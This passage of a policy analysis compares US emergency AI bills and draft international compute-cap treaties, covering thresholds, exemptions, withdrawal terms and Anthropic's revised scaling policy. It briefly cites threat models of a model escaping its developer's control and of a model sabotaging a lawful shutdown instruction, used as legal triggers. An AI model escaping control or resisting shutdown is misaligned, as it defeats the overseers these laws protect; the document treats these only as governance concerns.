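Two American bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let an official restrict AI in an emergency. Both leave training lawful by default, so neither lifts a cap.

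| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Finding | an imminent catastrophic risk | a serious incident has already happened |
| What it can stop | training, release and internal use | release and access, but not training |
| Duration | up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | no stated limit |
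| First review | a hearing within the department | an appeal to the same Secretary |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include help with building weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the Secretary can act before anyone gets hurt.

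The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both use all their time, the Secretary has 5 days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different, a safeguard that MIRI's 30-day rule lacks.

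A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order is issued, a court can suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, but since *Chadha* it could cancel one only by passing a law.

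The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar for harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and also covers a model that sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down. But the Secretary can issue an order only after such an incident. The company has 48 hours to appeal and gets an answer within five days, and the order stays in force meanwhile. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill requires the government to check that companies have obeyed.

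The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act could conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The FRONTIER Act makes its section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law is exempt from this rule only if it expressly refers to that section, and a short amendment to the AI Kill Switch Act could add the reference.

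One official can safely have such broad powers for a few weeks because a mistaken order mainly delays a developer and leaves its chips idle. An official who mistakenly lifted a cap for 45 days could not undo the resulting training, so a compute law should not copy this procedure for exemptions. Emergency orders also do not make up for an outdated number. Section 8 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to smaller models derived from one already under an order. If better methods produced an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Secretary could not use this section to stop it.

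### Making the number easier to lower than to raise

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce "may by regulation increase" the compute figure but may not reduce it. Every two years the official must consider whether an increase is warranted. The bill also requires the official to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are normally a reason to lower the figure.

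There is some logic to raising a reporting threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it covers only a small number of the most advanced systems. As companies use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, including some whose models regulators already understand. In the 1990s, ordinary computers kept becoming fast enough to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer under US export controls, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers.

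A cap, by contrast, is meant to keep everyone below a certain capability. That capability is just as dangerous however many companies can reach it, so the number has to fall as methods improve.

Congress could reverse the FRONTIER Act's rule by changing one word, so that an agency could lower the figure but not raise it. Raising it would then take an Act of Congress. This avoids the entrenchment problem because the law would not bind a later Congress. A simple majority could still raise the figure, subject to the filibuster and the president's veto, but it would have to do so openly.

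For decades, American law has let the Energy Department tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them. In 2001 the department adopted a stricter standard for air conditioners. The next administration tried to replace it with a milder one, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that this was illegal. Congress can still loosen the standards, and in May 2025 it cancelled one for gas-fired water heaters. A one-way compute cap would likewise stop an agency from raising the limit but leave the legislature free to do so.

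The main argument for letting an agency lower the cap but only Congress raise it is that lowering it too far would delay research until Congress corrected the error, while raising it too far could let somebody train a dangerous model in the meantime. Developers also have far more money to lobby for a higher cap than anyone has to lobby for a lower one.

Opponents can point out that waiting for Congress to raise a cap can also do harm. A cap that fell too far could hold up medical research or shut universities out of the field, and a divided Congress might take years to raise it. An agency that disliked AI could keep lowering the cap until it had banned nearly all training, which Congress never voted for. Companies that already owned large models might support this, because it would protect them from new competitors. Officials who know they can't reverse a reduction may also put it off until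 the evidence is overwhelming, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. If safety research showed that larger models were safe, the cap would still block them until Congress raised it.

Limits on the agency's power would meet some of these objections. Congress could let it lower the cap by at most a factor of 3 each year, and never below 10^22 FLOP. Starting from 10^25, the agency could then lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. If methods improved sixfold each year, the cap would still become eight times looser in effect over that period, compared with 216 times looser without any cuts. Making cuts expire unless Congress confirms them would make officials less reluctant to act, but inaction would again loosen the cap.

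Congress could also write the reductions into the law, so that the cap falls by a factor of 3 each year unless Congress votes to stop it. People who want a looser cap would then have to win that vote. But the schedule would probably be wrong. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, as Patel and Han found for small models, the cap would be about 25 times stricter after five years than its drafters intended. If they improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it would be about 400 times looser. An agency with power to speed up the schedule, but not to slow it down, could correct only the second error.

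In a treaty, a one-way rule would let the Director-General's reduction stand until both the United States and China agreed to reverse it. Neither government could then weaken the cap by refusing to act, but the rule would give an international official more power over American and Chinese industry than either country is likely to accept. A milder version would keep the reduction in force if either government supported it. Each would then have to trust the other not to support cuts for its own advantage, as it might if, for example, it had trained larger models before the treaty began.

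## When a compute limit may be exceeded or left

A government that cannot get a compute cap raised may still have two lawful options. It can ask for an exemption, which leaves the cap in force for everyone else, or it can withdraw from the treaty. Three drafts deal with these options very differently.

| | Miotti (2023) | MIRI's treaty (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the treaty lasts | no stated end | unlimited | five years, with a possible extension of two |
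| Exemptions from the cap | none | for activities judged safe | none |
| Notice of withdrawal | six months | twelve months | four months |
| Reason for withdrawal | extraordinary events | extraordinary events | extraordinary events |
| What happens to the leaver's chips | nothing | it gives them up or disables them | nothing |

### Exemptions in MIRI's treaty

Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets the technical body exempt activities from the 10^24 FLOP cap. Exemptions can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

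The technical body must supervise any exempted run above the cap. The ordinary rules for runs above 10^22 FLOP presumably also apply. If so, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, the developer may use only approved techniques, and the technical body can pause training if the model shows worrying abilities.

The supervision is strict, but the clause leaves out several of the seven parts that an escape clause needs.

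| Part | What Article IV provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | the activity is safe, with no need for an emergency |
| Decider | the Director-General, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Standard of proof | none |
| Scope | an activity, with no upper limit on compute |
| Duration | none |
| Cost of use | none |
| Route back | no rule on what happens to the finished model |

The most serious gap is that the scope of exemptions is undefined. An exemption for medical technology could cover one training run at 10^25 FLOP or every run by every drug company at 10^27 FLOP. The drafters leave many details to annexes, and a real treaty would have to define the scope of exemptions there.

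An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a different flaw. Its 15-member Executive Council needs a two-thirds vote to grant an exemption, but only a simple majority of the members present to confirm a change to the cap itself. With a quorum of ten, six votes are enough. Governments that lacked the votes to exempt one large medical run could therefore raise the cap for everybody, provided the Director-General proposed it. The later draft avoids this by giving both countries a veto over either decision.

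### Finke's conditions for relaxing a cap

Finke asks what should happen before a cap rises or ends. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that a few weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it.
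- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state can still leave if its view of AI changes.
- Verifiability means that the parties can tell, from evidence they all trust, whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect AI to raise economic growth substantially. He then grades seven kinds of condition.

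| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | medium | low | high | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| A global AI development project | medium | low | high | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
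| Conditions specified later | not graded | high | not graded | medium |

(Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although his table says medium.)

Finke ranks his criteria but gives them no numerical weights. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30 and the absence of incidents scores 21. Withdrawal for extraordinary events scores 17, the lowest of the six fully graded conditions. Finke still recommends a withdrawal clause, in case an outsider catches up.

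Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It scores well on accuracy because it concerns the risks themselves, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developer opening the challenge to the public. Relaxing a treaty's cap after the first result would have been premature.

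Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents under the cap is also weak evidence of how larger models would behave. If lifting the cap requires a global AI project, any state whose participation is compulsory could keep the cap in force by staying out.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the relaxation conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

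The extension requires agreement, so a government that wants the cap to end can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension, and let the treaty expire. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing for larger runs, and his own five-year term has this weakness. Extending the cap automatically for two years when the parties disagree would remove the incentive to refuse, though some governments might then hesitate to sign. MIRI's treaty has no expiry date, so the cap stays in place if a government refuses to agree. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years, among other conditions.

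### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke derives his four-month notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre:

1. A state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a site for them.
2. A signatory learns of this and gives notice of withdrawal.
3. The signatory needs to be free of the cap before the outsider can start training, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction time.
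4. Developers plan to build a gigawatt data centre in as little as 12 months, but the fastest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four.

The calculation assumes that the signatory finds out on the first day. If its intelligence service needs two months to identify the site, the outsider could finish two months before the notice period ends.

It also assumes a fairly high cap, equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. If each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt site can run about 700,000 of them. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, they would reach MIRI's cap in about 24 minutes. At the same efficiency, an outsider could reach it in 12 days with 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Finke acknowledges that the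 notice period would shorten if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build, so by his reasoning a treaty with MIRI's cap might need only a few weeks' notice.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a departing state must use the twelve months before it leaves to help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train models above the limits. It must either move every cluster larger than 16 H100s and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

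Finke's treaty requires four months' notice and MIRI's requires twelve because the periods protect different governments. The shorter period protects the state that leaves, which might lose its lead if it had to wait longer. MIRI's gives the remaining states time to see the chips removed. Neither period would make much sense in the other treaty, because twelve months' notice without the removal of chips would only postpone a race, and a state that had given up its chips would gain nothing by leaving after four months.

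MIRI's withdrawal terms are so severe that a government with many chips has little reason to use them. If it wants to train a larger model, it will do better to keep its hardware and break the treaty than to withdraw. Breaking the treaty would risk sanctions or an attack, but a lawful withdrawal wouldn't protect it from an attack over that model either. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find such terms in earlier treaties, and concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce.

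A stronger barrier would be a set of switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Another would be chips that work only while several countries keep renewing their licences. These would make the removal rule enforceable, but either government could also use a switch to cripple the other's AI services in an unrelated dispute.

### A pandemic or a cyberattack

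Suppose a new virus is spreading and a public laboratory wants to train a biological model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under MIRI's treaty, the Director-General could allow it as medical technology unless the United States or China objected. Under Finke's treaty, the laboratory's government would have to either persuade the other parties to relax the cap or withdraw with four months' notice. Withdrawal would be too slow for a pandemic and would also free that country's developers from the cap for every other purpose.

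The laboratory should have to show that a smaller model is not good enough and that no existing model will do. It could fail the second condition, because MIRI's treaty lets people keep running models trained before it took effect, including dozens above the cap. The training run would take about six days on 10,000 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. Vaccine trials would take much longer, so the laboratory should also explain which stage of vaccine development the model would shorten.

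Inspectors could confirm the run's purpose reasonably well, because the developer has to show them its code and training data. Confining the finished model to that purpose is harder, since a model that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a virus. The inspectors could hold the model's weights and let outside researchers query it instead of giving them copies.

A request during a cyberattack is less convincing. The attack may end before anyone can train and test a new model, so the applicant is preparing for the next attack and can use an ordinary procedure. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack computer networks before other AI systems have secured them, which is a serious reason to prepare early. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a foreign government could not tell from the training data how the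 owner would use the model. Other governments would probably demand a similar model unless they shared control of the first.

### Safety research above the cap

Safety researchers may need an exemption from the compute cap before anyone can relax it. Scher and colleagues expect that much harder problems in alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, will appear only in very capable systems. Experiments on small models could miss these problems.

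Two of the conditions that Finke sketches require a model above a set level of ability. One also requires the model to resist attempts to misuse it, and the other requires researchers to be able to explain its outputs fully. If no model can reach the required level under the cap, nobody can meet either condition without an exemption. Better training methods might eventually allow a model to reach it, but MIRI's treaty also bans research on those methods. A treaty that combined the cap, the research ban and either condition could accidentally make the cap permanent.

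The Director-General would also decide on exemptions for safety research, and every developer would have a reason to describe its next model that way. To identify genuine safety research, the technical body could require applicants to publish their research question beforehand, state the smallest model needed to answer it, and show why existing models are not enough. Researchers outside the company could then judge the application.

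This exemption is the easiest to confine in some respects. Researchers don't need to sell or release the model, so inspectors can keep it in an isolated building and delete it afterwards. But if the model turned out to be able to escape human control, the experiment would have created the system the cap was meant to prevent. Increasing compute in small steps would reduce this danger. If each permit allowed at most three times the compute of the largest model already studied, researchers starting at 10^24 FLOP would need three permits to pass 10^25.

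### A recession

A recession is the easiest of these emergencies to prove but the weakest reason to exceed a compute cap. Limits on government spending often make exceptions for recessions because borrowing can quickly replace lost demand. A larger training run does little for unemployed workers, and a bad economy doesn't make the resulting model safer.

Neither draft gives a government much basis for exceeding or leaving the cap because of a recession. MIRI's exemption depends on safety, and the withdrawal clauses require extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty, which would not include an ordinary recession. A government could argue that the cap had caused the recession, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

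No single training run would end a recession, so the government would need a general suspension of the limit. Every model trained during the suspension would remain after the economy recovered. Financial support is a better remedy. MIRI's plan suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. Developers could also still earn money from their existing models.

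### A rival outside the treaty

A non-member state that approaches the cap is doing only what members may do. If the cap is well below the compute used to train the largest existing models, as in MIRI's treaty, the non-member is still behind, because members can keep using their older models. Finke's worry that it would roughly catch up applies to a cap set close to the frontier. A drafter could make the escape clause apply only once the non-member exceeds the cap, but members would then have even less time to respond.

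Under Finke's treaty, each government decides for itself whether progress by a country outside the treaty justifies withdrawal. Under MIRI's treaty, a member with credible evidence may act against such a country, with force as a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews the action. The evidence would come mainly from intelligence services, because inspectors have no right to enter that country's territory.

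Intelligence reports that an outsider has secretly exceeded the cap could easily mislead. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a breach in a given year, and an intelligence service reports one in 90 per cent of the years when it happens and in 10 per cent of the years when it doesn't. A report is then correct only about a third of the time (0.045 ÷ 0.14), so a government that lifted the cap after every report would usually be responding to a breach that had not happened.

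A cap is also less likely to last when more governments can suspend it alone. If two governments each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm every year, and a suspension by either frees both, the cap has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If both must raise the alarm, the chance is about 98 per cent. These figures hold only if the alarms are independent, and real governments may rely on the same misleading source. Requiring agreement could also prevent a justified suspension, because a government friendly to the outsider could deny a real breach.

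People support a compute cap because they fear a race to build larger models, but a rival's progress is also the most likely reason to lift it. In 1938, for example, reports of larger Japanese battleships led the remaining naval powers to raise the limit for everyone. Even if reports of a rival's progress were correct, a clause triggered by that progress would restart the race when the competitors were close together and had the least time for safety tests. The clause could also speed up the outsider. If members bought chips and prepared large runs in case the clause came into use, the outsider would see this and have a reason to hurry.

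Whether matching the outsider helps depends on the danger. A model of similar strength may deter an attack or defend against one if the main threat is a hostile government with a powerful tool it controls. But if the main threat is a system that nobody can control, every additional developer adds to the danger. If each project had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would rise from 10 per cent with the outsider alone to 27 per cent if the United States and China responded with projects of their own.

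Scher and colleagues worry mostly about loss of control, so they would try to stop the outsider instead of matching it. But they estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without worldwide enforcement, would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Stopping an outsider by force would be especially dangerous if the outsider had nuclear weapons.

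### Anthropic's condition about competitors

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has made a similar change to a voluntary commitment. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) reports that in February the company removed its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to wording reported by Axios and relayed in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the company will delay a dangerous model only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead". The appendix was still in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026).

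Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another justification for the change. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. A compute cap with no exit could likewise encourage developers to undercount their operations.

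As reported, the condition restrains a company only while it has a significant lead, and pausing shrinks that lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its competitors and considers anything over three months significant. After pausing for about three months, it could resume, however dangerous its next model is. If two leading companies were level and both had this condition, neither would have to pause. Each company also decides for itself whether its lead is still significant.

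A national cap would remove part of this difficulty because it would bind all domestic competitors at once, but not foreign ones. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

### Whether states would join without this exit

The best argument for an exit tied to rivals is that governments might refuse to sign without one. Finke expects governments to want a realistic way out because their views on AI's risks and benefits will change faster than their views on most other subjects. He also thinks a government with too little freedom under the treaty is more likely to violate it, especially if the other parties cannot enforce it through the chips.

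Such a government would need the right to leave written into the treaty, because international law would give it little help otherwise. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state may also be able to plead a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests an outsider's rise as a likely example. But this plea normally covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a compute treaty would foresee this one.

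The same exit may discourage other governments from joining. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could give four months' notice, withdraw, and start larger runs while it was still ahead. China might reasonably think the clause lets the United States restart the race when it suits.

The argument about joining supports a withdrawal clause better than it supports a right to suspend the cap when a rival outside the agreement advances. Withdrawal is public, takes months and ends the other parties' obligations to the state that leaves, so a government has reason to use it only for a grave threat. During the notice period, the other parties can offer a shared defensive project or sanctions against the rival. A government that could suspend the cap immediately would have less reason to wait for such offers.

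### A permit for one run

A permit lets one developer exceed the cap once, while a suspension lifts the cap for everyone. Suppose someone outside the agreement has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's cap. The members could permit a single run of the same size, or they could suspend the cap for 90 days. In that time, five data centres each running at 10^19 FLOP/s could train about 130 such models, and the members would have to track them all afterwards.

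A permit that stayed close to its purpose would need at least these terms:

- It names the developer, the site, the dates and the purpose.
- It sets a maximum amount of compute, which includes any later training of the same model.
- Inspectors from both governments hold the weights from the start, so neither the developer nor its government can keep a private copy.
- The developer may not sell access to the model or use its outputs to train others.
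- The inspectors delete the model on a set date unless the decider approves a new application to keep it.

These terms can confine a model much better than they can confine what people learn from training it. The staff will remember which methods worked and may use them in smaller runs that need no permit.

A suspension would let several teams try different approaches, spare officials from choosing which company gets to train the largest model, and avoid the delay of examining each application. If nobody knows which approach will work against a fast-moving threat, a single permit may go to the wrong team. In that case, the decider could issue three or four permits, which would still lead to far fewer large models than a suspension would.

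The technical body can also grant so many permits that the cap becomes a licensing system. A yearly limit on the total compute used under all permits would prevent this. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, for example, the body could approve three runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a fourth applicant seeking a run of that size would have to wait or persuade the governments to change the limit.

A permit also needs the consent of every government that can veto it. In a pandemic, the United States and China would both want a vaccine, so they would have reason to agree on the permit's terms. But if the United States wanted to match a model built by a country outside the agreement that was friendly to China, China could refuse. The United States would then have to accept that country's advantage, act against the country or give notice of withdrawal.
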